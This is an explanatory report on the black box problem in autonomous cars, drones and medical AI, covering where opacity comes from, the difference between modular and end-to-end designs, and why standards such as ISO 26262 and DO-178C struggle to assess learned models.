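# The black box problem in autonomous systems and the assessment of their safety

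## What makes an autonomous system a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot follow how it turns one into the other. Many self-driving cars, drones and medical tools now contain such a component because their makers train software on examples where earlier engineers would have written rules. The black box problem is the difficulty of judging whether such a system is safe. Assessors can see what it does, but without knowing why, they have little basis for predicting what it will do next.

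An incident in tests by Motional, a developer of driverless cars, shows how hard it can be to tell why an autonomous system acts as it does. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, the Motional engineer Tomov (2026) recounts that a car kept stopping near a traffic cone, which the operator on board took to be the cause. Researchers removed the cone, but the car stopped again. The team had connected an experimental display to the car's planner, which chooses the car's path. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

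Ordinary drivers have had similar experiences, which they call phantom braking, with no display to consult. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation covering about 695,000 Tesla cars with driver-assistance software. Drivers typically complained that their car, at highway speed and with nothing ahead in the lane, lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. When it closed the case in June 2026, NHTSA (2026) had identified no collisions, and complaints had fallen to a handful. It named no definite cause, noting only that some of the behaviour coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and it expressly declined to rule out a defect.

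### Weights in place of written rules

Suppose a programmer writes a braking rule by hand. If there is no object in the lane, the car carries on. If there is an object and the car would reach it within three seconds at its present speed, the car brakes hard; otherwise, it slows down. This rule is a decision tree, a chain of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to an action. When the car stops for no apparent reason, an engineer can trace the recorded measurements through the tree to the line that produced the stop. A sensor may have returned a false distance, or three seconds may have been a poor choice, but in either case the engineer can read the line and change it.

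A neural network has no such lines. It is a very large arithmetical formula that developers assemble from simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, so that its output is

*f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

where the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is one more adjustable number. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. In a car, the first layer might receive the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and the last might give a steering angle or a braking force.

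A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the network's weights, which usually start out random. The program feeds the network an example, such as a recorded moment from a human driver's trip, compares the output with what the driver did, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a great many repetitions, the outputs match the examples closely and the developers put the network into use. Because the developers wrote only the training program and chose the examples, nobody can find a written rule about traffic cones by opening the file that stores the weights.

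A neural network is hard to understand partly because of its size. A network with 1,000 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units each is tiny by current standards, but it has two million weights. Reading them nonstop at one per second would take about 23 days. Someone who had read them all still could not say why the car stopped, because in general no single weight represents a cone or a stopped car. Whatever the network has learned about stopped cars is spread across many weights, which also contribute to other outputs.

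A neural network's developers can see every number inside it, but they lack a way of turning those numbers into reasons. Still, learned models and decision trees differ only in degree in how easy they are to understand. Wood and Rebera (2026) acknowledge in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that small learned models can be simple enough to understand. Conversely, most readers could not understand a hand-written tree with a hundred thousand branches.

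### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who does not know how it reaches its outputs. Unreadable weights are only one cause. Much of the later literature builds on *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), in which Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and workings of the model itself.

A system can be a black box because companies deliberately keep its code and data from competitors. Sometimes they also want to stop people from gaming the system, which may be possible for those who know exactly how it works. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) includes this concern in its list of obstacles to transparency. A system can also be opaque because the reader lacks the skill to understand it. Most surgeons who received the complete source code of a diagnostic tool would not understand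 the tool any better. The model's own workings are a harder problem, because training adjusts a huge number of quantities together to reduce an error, and the result may not break down into steps that a person would reason through.

These sources call for different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert can read code on a layperson's behalf, but neither helps much with a network that its own makers cannot understand. Public argument often confuses these sources. A company that calls its car a black box may mean that nobody can trace the car's decision, or that it would rather not disclose the information it has.

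Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about military systems, classify opacity differently. A system is opaque *in practice* when people could understand it if there were enough of them, with enough time and skill. They regard "illiteracy", Burrell's word for the missing skill, as too narrow here, since a fully competent engineer may also fail when a model has too many connections to examine. If a developer also retrains and replaces the model every few weeks, a reviewer may still be studying a version that is no longer in use. A system is opaque *in principle* when no human, developer or user, can understand it. Wood and Rebera write that this can happen when the relevant mathematics is unknown, when the layers of a model have no meaning that people can identify, or when a system rewrites its own program while running, so that nobody can later be sure which code was running. They conclude that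 virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

The second half of that conclusion is open to doubt. Mathematics that nobody has worked out yet is a limit of present knowledge, and a program that rewrites itself could in many cases keep a log of its changes. Research or better engineering might therefore remove some of the obstacles described as existing "in principle". The difference may not matter much to a person who must approve a vehicle this year, but it affects whether money spent on making models understandable could ever pay off.

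### Opaque to whom?

Opacity is a person's lack of knowledge, so the same system can be opaque to one person and fairly clear to another. For example, in each of two crashes, a Toyota Highlander running software from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked suddenly in daylight, and a motorcyclist following it ran into it and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA. The riders could know only that the car in front had stopped. Zoox had the software and the recordings, and it told NHTSA that the system "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision", a statement NHTSA quoted when it closed the case. The public recall notice of March 2025 described situations that could set off the braking, including a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind (NHTSA, 2025).

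That knowledge is enough for a recall, but an engineer who wants to be sure that other road users will not trigger the same response needs to know which features of the approaching motorcycle led the system to predict a collision. A passenger needs to know far less, perhaps only whether the car has detected a real hazard. A regulator needs to know how often the braking happens across the fleet and whether the software update stopped it, and can learn this more from records than from the system's weights.

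Andrada, Clowes and Smart point out in *Varieties of Transparency* that users and regulators may need different information even when both are asking whether they can trust a system. The Tesla case supports this. In February and March 2022, the company released updates aimed at the programming behind the unexpected braking, so its engineers must have had some idea of what contributed to it, while the drivers had none. A description of a system as opaque is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom the system is opaque.

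### Degrees of autonomy

An autonomous system carries out a task that normally needs human judgement, without human input at the time. Most systems fall somewhere between full autonomy and none. Software that marks a suspicious patch on a scan only advises a clinician, who decides what to do. A system with a human *in the loop* needs a person's approval before it proceeds to the next step. With a human *on the loop*, the system proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can step in, as a safety driver does in a test car. The most autonomous systems act without supervision, like a drone that has flown beyond the range of its operator's radio.

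The further a system moves along this scale, the more its opacity matters. Wood and Rebera illustrate this with a camera system that learned from examples to flag possible threats. It flags an unarmed person, for reasons its users could not have predicted. If the system only advises, a guard looks at the footage, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same software is in a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, no guard is there to catch the error. The users also could not easily have restricted the weapon beforehand to situations where it would not make such mistakes, because they did not know which mistakes to expect.

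Keeping a human supervisor helps only if that person can act in time. Tesla's drivers mostly could, by pressing the accelerator to override the braking. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, cites figures that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the US workplace-safety agency. They show at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox vehicles during 2024 and 2025. The test drivers supervising these vehicles were hurt before they could intervene. Supervisors may also develop automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over their own observation.

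Opacity also weakens supervision in a less obvious way. To step in promptly, a supervisor needs some expectation of when the system will fail. Motional's operator mistakenly believed that cones made the car stop. Someone with that belief would have been on guard near cones but might well have relaxed on a clear road, where the car could also stop.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

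*Transparency* and *interpretability* are both used as opposites of opacity, but they mean different things. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, including how it was made and how it has performed, to those who need it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model computes its output. A company that published all of its network's weights and training data would be highly transparent about a model that nobody can interpret. If it instead ran its cars on a ten-line decision tree and kept the tree as a trade secret, the model would be interpretable but the company would not be transparent about it.

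Transparency is a broader idea than explainability, and Larsson and Heintz argue for keeping it broad. They describe research on "explainable AI" as focused closely on the model, whereas transparency also covers who owns the code, how much users understand and where the data came from. The term can mislead, because philosophers of technology also call a tool transparent when its user stops noticing it, which Andrada and colleagues name "transparency-in-use". A robotaxi ride so smooth that the passenger forgets about the software is transparent only in this sense.

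An *explanation* is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a particular output. It deals with one event, such as a single stop on a particular road, while interpretability concerns a model in general. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method that runs after the model has produced its output, and it may not identify the real cause. A *faithful explanation* gives the actual cause of the output, not just a plausible one.

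The traffic cone example shows why the last of these, faithfulness, needs its own name. "It stopped because of the cone" was a good explanation by everyday standards, because it was short and fitted what everyone could see, but it was false. The researchers showed this by removing the cone. This is a sound test of faithfulness in general: if an explanation names the true cause, removing that cause should change the behaviour, unless a second cause would have produced the same behaviour.

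Tomov says Motional's display is faithful because the concepts it shows, such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle", also determine how the car drives. Explanations in fluent natural language may be easy to understand but inaccurate. Eoin Kenny, one of the MIT researchers who built the display with Motional, made the same argument to MIT News and stressed that misleading explanations are dangerous when the stakes are high. Both men are describing their own invention, but the distinction between faithful and easily understood explanations holds however well the display works. Even a faithful explanation can be incomplete. "The planner registered a stopped vehicle" gives the true cause of the braking but does not explain why the planner registered one on an empty stretch of road.

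### Safety and reliability

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm in the conditions of use. *Reliability* is the probability that a system performs as required for a stated time or distance in stated conditions. Because the two often rise together, a measure of reliability can be mistaken for a measure of safety.

A system can be reliable without being safe. In one case from Richman's account, a Waymo vehicle braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver was injured and needed 175 days off work. If the requirement were only that the car stop before it reaches a pedestrian, a car that braked like this every time would be perfectly reliable, but it would keep injuring the people inside. The stop may still have been right, given the alternative, but a reliability figure could not settle that, because the requirement left out the occupants.

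Phantom braking in Teslas was nearly the opposite. Cars that slow down for no reason are not performing as required, and hundreds of owners complained to the regulator, NHTSA. But NHTSA closed the case partly because it saw a low demonstrated hazard. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

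## Why can cars, drones and medical AI rarely say how they decide?

Engineers can trace part of how most learned systems reach a decision, and how far they get depends on how the developer divided the work. Suppose a driverless car brakes when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. In some cars, an engineer can check whether the software detected a person. In others, the engineer can see only the camera images that went in, the path that came out, and a great many numbers in between.

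### A car built from modules

The conventional design for a driverless car is a modular pipeline, a chain of programs that each pass their results to the next. Perception software turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. Localisation software works out where the car is. The planner picks a path that accounts for where other road users are likely to go, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking.

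For the pedestrian, the list might hold the entry "person, 18 metres ahead, walking towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second". A car travelling at 10 metres per second would reach that point in 1.8 seconds. By then the person would have walked another 2.5 metres and could be in front of the car, so the planner chooses a path that ends in a stop. If the car had failed to stop, an engineer could check the list in the recording. The fault lay in perception or the sensors if the pedestrian was missing from the list, and in a later stage if the entry was correct.

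Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say that the modular design makes faults easy to locate, but that its main weakness is that errors pass from one module to the next and accumulate. If the perception module leaves out a pedestrian, even an excellent planner cannot brake for them. When that module is a neural network, the engineer can see that it left the pedestrian out but not why.

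The list also leaves out information. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Such a list would omit a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder unless somebody had thought to include it. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, made this point in an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In his view, nobody can write down a set of variables sufficient for driving well.

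### One network from sensors to path

An end-to-end system takes in sensor data and puts out a path or steering commands, and its developers train everything in between as a single network. Let *x* stand for the sensor data, *g* for the part of the network that does the work of perception and *h* for the part that plans, so that

path = *h*(*g*(*x*))

In a modular system, developers can train *g* on images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and build *h*, which plans the path, separately. The output of *g* is then a list that a person can check. In end-to-end training, developers compare only the final path with a good one. The training program works backwards from the error, through *h* and into *g*, and adjusts the weights of both. As a result, *g*(*x*) can be any set of numbers that helps *h* produce a good path, which engineers call an embedding. If the system misses a pedestrian,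 an engineer who inspects *g*(*x*) finds these numbers instead of a list of objects.

Tesla gave up a modular approach when it made this change. Understanding AI reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said at a conference that the company had used that approach "because it was so much easier to debug".

The two designs can be combined. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that developers can keep separate modules and still train them together. They can also train some of those modules to output a readable list alongside the embedding. How far an engineer can trace a particular car's decisions depends on which intermediate results it produces in readable form, and this can't be inferred from the label "end-to-end".

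### What the developers say they use

Waymo has published the most detailed description. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides the company's model into three learned parts. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are clear, it can prompt the car to turn round. A "world decoder" uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Embeddings pass between the parts, and training sends errors back through all of them. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road in a form that other software can check.

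In the case of the pedestrian behind the van, Waymo's engineers can look up whether the encoder registered a person and where. But the decoder also received an embedding with that entry, and the engineers cannot directly read how much the embedding contributed to the braking.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) confirms that the company now uses fewer, larger models. It rejects "pure" end-to-end driving as prone to black box failures and describes a separate layer in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo says this layer also uses AI, so it may be hard to trace why it rejected a path. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale. The article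 points out that Waymo would benefit if regulators adopted its standards, since it has had years longer than its rivals to meet them.

Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD (Supervised), is built around a neural network that learns to imitate safe human driving, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's page of evidence for its European application to exempt the software from parts of the existing rules. Tesla writes that the path rests on "a continuous probabilistic optimization", and that this makes it incompatible with traditional deterministic regulations. A deterministic rule, such as a hand-written braking rule, ties a fixed condition to a fixed response. An optimiser looks for the best path by some overall measure, so there may be no single condition that accounts for the result. According to Teslarati, a news site about the company, Elluswamy has also said that Tesla built tools for interpreting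 and testing the network, including one that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene in milliseconds.

The London company Wayve is the most explicit advocate of the end-to-end approach. The company, which launched supervised rides with Uber in London in September, describes its technology as "based on end-to-end AI" (Wayve, 2026). *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a set of slides by one of its vice presidents, contrasts this approach with the "conventional" system and advertises that the cars need no high-definition maps. However, Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram, and there is no published account of how it works.

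Wayve's customers, like outsiders, have difficulty seeing how its driving system decides. Nissan plans to put the system in a van, and its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called it the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into", Shirouzu reports in *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that neither technology was clearly safer than the other.

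### Driving models that write text

Some newer driving models generate sentences as well as a path. Engineers call them vision-language-action models because they take in images and language and produce actions. Wayve's Lingo-2 was the first to be tested on public roads, according to *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* (Izzy Wood, 2024).

The chipmaker Nvidia offers a family of such models, called Alpamayo, to other developers. According to NVIDIA (2026), encoders first convert the video from several cameras, the car's recent motion and any typed instruction into tokens, the small numerical units that language models process. A reasoning model then writes a short text, which for the pedestrian might be "slow down because a person is stepping out from behind the van". Finally, a component called the action expert generates the path as 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, covering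 the next 6.4 seconds. Internally it works with accelerations and curvatures, which limits the path to movements a car can make.

The action expert works from the reasoning model's internal representation, which contains much more than the written reason. So although the reason comes before the path and feeds into it, it may not be the missing record of how the system decided. The technical paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), reports that extra training raised the consistency between reasons and actions by 37%, so the two must sometimes have disagreed before that training. Experiments are needed to test whether the written reasons are faithful.

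The published Alpamayo models run in data centres, where developers use them as teachers for smaller student models. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output and then drives the car. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with such students around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A student trained to copy only the teacher's driving path will not produce reasons, and the teacher's reason for the same scene would be only a guess at what led to the student's path.

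Language also gives people a new way to cause accidents. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examined SimLingo, a research model that accepts instructions. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. The car has to recognise that it should refuse, and the developer has to find out which of countless possible wordings it will wrongly obey.

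### Drones: learned flight and learned recognition

A conventional drone keeps its course with a formula that an engineer can read. In its simplest form, the software measures how far the drone is from where it should be, multiplies the distance by a fixed number and changes the motor speeds accordingly. If the drone tilts forward sharply, an engineer can see from the log that it had fallen behind its intended position.

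Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a network that improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each moment *t* the network receives the state of the drone, such as its position, speed and tilt, and puts out an action, such as a command for each motor. The developer writes a reward *r*, which for a racing drone might be positive for progress towards the next gate and strongly negative for a crash. The training program adjusts the weights to increase the total reward still to come, which Atakishiyev and colleagues give in its standard form for driving:

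*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *γ* is a number no greater than 1, and a smaller *γ* makes distant rewards count for less. The developer can read the reward line by line, but it defines only what the drone should achieve, not how. The trained network may bank the drone early into a turn for a reason that appears nowhere in the reward.

In April 2025, a drone entered by Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing championship in Abu Dhabi and then beat human champions. It had one forward-facing camera, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning sent commands directly to the motors, without a conventional controller. Engineers can record the network's inputs and its command to each motor, but a network like this may not contain a planned route that they could compare with the one the drone flew.

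To recognize objects, a drone that avoids obstacles or follows a vehicle typically uses a network that draws a box around something in the camera image and attaches a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.91". The operator sees the box but cannot trace how the network produced it from the pixels. The same is true of a car's perception software.

Military drones use recognition and tracking to keep going when the radio link fails. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. After an operator picks a target on the video screen, the kit can steer the drone to it, even if the target moves and jamming has cut the connection.

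When a drone loses its link to the operator, the effect on supervision depends on what the drone does next. A camera drone usually follows a written rule to hover, land or return to its takeoff point, so an operator who knows the setting can predict what it will do without seeing it. A strike drone with terminal guidance continues its attack, and the operator can no longer see whether the tracker has switched from a military truck to the bus beside it. Wood and Rebera warn that nobody may then be able to stop a mistaken attack. The impact may well destroy the drone's own recording, leaving investigators with only the video from before the link failed.

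### Medicine: an image, a score and a paragraph

Medical AI includes several quite different kinds of software, and what a clinician can see differs with each.

An image classifier takes in a scan or photograph and puts out a probability of disease. Its network reduces the image, layer by layer, to a single number *z*, and converts it into a probability with

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The software flags the image if *p* is above a threshold that the developer chose. LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, does this without a doctor interpreting the image. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR. Clinic staff take the photographs, and the software displays an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months.

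LumineticsCore resembles a modular car in that its developers built it from separate detectors for signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, according to Michael Abràmoff and colleagues' report of its clinical trial (2018). The developers can therefore inspect intermediate results, while the clinic receives the recommendation. Other classifiers calculate a probability directly from the image, and some display a coloured overlay of the regions that affected the result. A radiologist cannot tell from an overlay on a lung whether the network responded to a tumour or to a feature in the same part of the image that merely correlates with one.

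A risk score works from a patient's records. The simplest kind uses the same formula for *p*, but *z* is a sum that anybody could check. Take an invented score for the risk of a dangerous infection:

*z* = −6 + 0.03 × heart rate + 0.5 × blood lactate

A patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate level of 4 has a *z* of −0.7 and a risk of about 33%. With a heart rate of 80, the risk would be about 17%, so a doctor can see how much the fast pulse added. Many newer scores instead add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees. A doctor can read each tree but couldn't work through the total at the bedside.

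Even a simple score can be a black box to the doctor who uses it. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, sold a widely used score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, describe it as a form of logistic regression, the method behind the invented score above, which is readable mathematics, but Epic treated the model as proprietary.

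Hospitals use language-model systems to draft notes from recorded consultations, summarise long records and answer clinical questions. The model repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token and the software selects one, often with an element of chance, so the same question can receive two different answers. The clinician sees fluent text, sometimes with links to guidelines or to the passage in the record that supports a statement, and can open those links to check it. If the draft says "left kidney" where the consultation was about the right one, the clinician can find the error by checking the recording, but the recording will not show how the model came to make it. If the clinician asks the model why it made the error, the model generates its explanation by the same process it used to write the draft.

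Of these systems, the language model appears to reveal the most about how it decides, but its decisions are probably the hardest to trace. The invented infection score comes with no explanation, yet a doctor can account for every percentage point with a pocket calculator.

### Why developers accept opacity

Learned models often perform better, and the evidence is strongest for images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that the network's five best guesses did not include the right category for 15.3% of the images. The next best entry, which used image features designed by people, failed on 26.2%.

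The case for using unreadable models is much weaker for risk scores. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with more complex machine learning for clinical prediction. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, they found no difference in performance on average. A hospital that buys an unreadable score may therefore be giving up an explanation without getting better predictions.

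Driving falls somewhere in between, and little public evidence isolates the benefit of learning. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning in difficult cases and, in simulation, 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. (Nvidia's later product page gives 35% for close encounters, but in the paper that figure is the reduction in how often the car left the road.) The planning gain is relative to a model that outputs only a path. That model was also a neural network, so the comparison shows the value of adding written reasons but does not show how either model would compare with hand-written rules. Tesla's collision figures do not isolate the benefit of learning either, because they compare its software with people driving Teslas.

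Developers also use learning because they do not know how to write the rules. "Stop at a red light" is easy to write, but it is hard to write a rule that decides whether a patch of red pixels is a traffic light, a brake light or a shop sign, in rain and at dusk. A car must also judge intentions, such as whether animals on the road mean to cross or stay put, an example Teslarati attributes to Elluswamy. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Shirouzu that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations that its programmers did not foresee.

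These statements come from companies with a product to sell, but Waymo, which criticises the pure end-to-end approach, agrees with them on this point. It describes learning from data what is relevant instead of relying on "brittle human priors", meaning assumptions that engineers build in by hand. The argument is convincing for perception and for reading intentions, but it is not a reason to avoid written limits on speed or braking distance. Waymo keeps such limits in the layer that checks each path.

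Retraining is practical because a developer can correct a fault without understanding it. In the cycle Waymo describes, a program called the Critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives as new training examples, and engineers test the retrained model in simulation before releasing it. Cost matters too. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that building a separate network for each application would overload the company, which wants to spread its costs over "one large intelligence".

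Reviewers' knowledge of a model goes out of date, and this problem is worse when outsiders cannot tell whether the model has changed. Tessie, an independent service that tracks Tesla's software, reproduces the company's release notes. Its *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026) lists version 14.3.1 of the driving software on 14 April, and its *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026) lists version 14.3.8 on 26 August. Both sets of notes open with the same items, including an upgrade to the network's training. Tesla's engineers presumably know whether the network changed between April and August or only the software around it, but an owner who reads the notes cannot tell.

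Commercial secrecy accounts for that last kind of opacity, and companies apply it selectively. NVIDIA lets anyone download the weights of its largest Alpamayo model but keeps private the roughly 115,000 hours of driving video used to train it. It has released a separate dataset of 1,700 hours under a restrictive licence. Outsiders can therefore run the model and examine its weights, but they cannot search the training data for scenes like one in which it failed.

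Waymo published a detailed account of its design in December 2025. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) links the publication to public concern after several incidents in which pets died. Waymo's engineers already knew the layout of their system, and the company published it when it needed the public's trust.

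## How does opacity get in the way of a safety assessment?

Established methods for assessing safety-critical software assume that engineers wrote it and that other engineers can read it. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard from 2011 for the electronic systems in road vehicles. Makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, which aviation authorities accept as a way to gain approval. Under both standards, engineers work out what could go wrong, write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, review the code and then test it.

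Suppose one car's emergency braking system follows the hand-written rule from earlier and brakes hard for any object in its lane that the car would reach within three seconds. Another car's system uses a neural network trained on camera images to recognise pedestrians and brake for them.

### Hazards and requirements

ISO 26262 starts from the harm that a failure could do. Engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the injuries (*S*, up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (*E*, up to 4), and for how hard it would be for anyone to avoid the harm (*C*, up to 3). The ratings determine an "automotive safety integrity level", and the standard's table boils down to a sum:

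*S* + *E* + *C* = 7 → level A, 8 → B, 9 → C, 10 → D

A driverless car's failure to brake for pedestrians in a city gets the maximum on all three ratings, so the level is D. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) explains that the standard's most rigorous development and testing requirements apply only at this level.

Both cars get the same rating, because the collision would be equally bad. But ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programmer's mistake, and a network can miss a pedestrian even when all its hardware and code work as intended. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) therefore recommended widening the standard's definition of a hazard to include harm without a malfunction. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, but engineers still have to find the conditions in which the network fails, and they cannot read them from its weights.

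Requirements are a bigger problem. The hand-written rule has a complete specification, which states what the car must do for any position and closing time, but no such specification exists for recognising a pedestrian. A first attempt might be "an upright figure on two legs, between one and two metres tall". This leaves out a wheelchair user and a crouching child, and it includes a statue. An engineer can add exceptions, but people recognise pedestrians without following any definition, and nobody has written down how they do it.

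Developers use labelled images in place of the missing definition, but each label gives the right answer only for its own image. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸². Most of these are noise, but the ones that could come from a real street vastly outnumber any training set. No document states what the network should do with the realistic images outside the training set, so an assessor has to ask a person to look at them.

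### Tracing and reviewing the code

Engineers trace requirements to code to check that nothing is missing, and trace code back to requirements to look for functions that nobody asked for. If the design adds behaviour that is not in the original requirements, DO-178C treats it as a "derived requirement", which the engineers must pass on to whoever is responsible for the safety assessment.

With the braking rule, this takes minutes. In a network, no part of the code corresponds to pedestrians, and any unrequested behaviour is spread across the weights. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an attempt to take a real learned component through DO-178C. The component reads airport signs in camera images, and its developers aimed for Level C, which covers software whose failure would have a major but not a hazardous effect. They found it practically infeasible to identify the derived requirements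 directly. A network like this might, for example, have learned to depend on the short grass around signs. No requirement would cover this dependence, and the network might miss a sign standing in snow.

Code review also loses most of its value. The code that runs a network is short, and a reviewer can easily confirm that it multiplies and adds correctly. But the same code could run a network that recognises cats, because everything specific to pedestrians is in the weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that traditional human review cannot verify the accuracy or consistency of a model that people cannot understand.

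### What test coverage measures

Testers of safety-critical code have to show how much of it their tests have exercised. The weakest measure is statement coverage, the share of lines that have run at least once. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, where the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The braking rule has two conditions, so three tests are enough:

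- an object in the lane, two seconds away: the car brakes hard
- an object beside the lane, two seconds away: it does not
- an object in the lane, five seconds away: it does not

If a programmer had forgotten to check the lane, the middle test would expose the mistake.

Full code coverage is easy to reach for a neural network and means almost nothing. The function *f* in each unit is often just max(0, *z*), which passes positive sums on and turns negative ones into zero. A programmer writes this line once, and a loop repeats it for every unit. A single image therefore runs all the code, and *Toward Certification* cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input did so. The same image would give 100% coverage of a network with random weights, so the measure cannot distinguish a network that recognises pedestrians from one that produces noise.

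Testers could instead try to cover the combinations of units that are switched on or off. The small network from the beginning of this report, with two layers of 1,000 units, has up to 2²⁰⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 10⁶⁰². In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a less demanding measure called neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test has switched on. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) later found that test sets with higher neuron coverage could expose fewer defects.

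Approval is still possible. *Toward Certification* argues that a learned component can meet every DO-178C objective at Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects and the standard demands much less. *Runway Sign Classifier* aims for Level C by running two dissimilar networks in parallel, and omits structural coverage because it considers the measure unrepresentative. For cars, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviewed every software requirement in ISO 26262 to determine which could apply to machine learning and how to adapt the others. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. These adaptations shift much of the assessor's attention from the code to the training data and test results, but a component can produce excellent test results for bad reasons.

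### Right for the wrong reason

A correct output is weak evidence that a system is safe if it resulted from luck or from a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. A self-driving car may stop for a cyclist whom its planner did not take into account. Shortcuts have a long history in medicine.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but the group decided not to use it on patients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), they decided this because a different model, trained on the same records, had learned a readable rule that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia.

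Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care and the treatment was so effective. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home, denying them the care that had kept such patients alive. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since the prediction was accurate there.

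The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the asthma rule too, although nobody had seen the rule inside it. They could have corrected for that rule, but they were more worried about similar patterns that the readable model had not happened to reveal.

John Zech and colleagues (2018) measured this kind of shortcut in a network they trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. The researchers scored the network by the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.82 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

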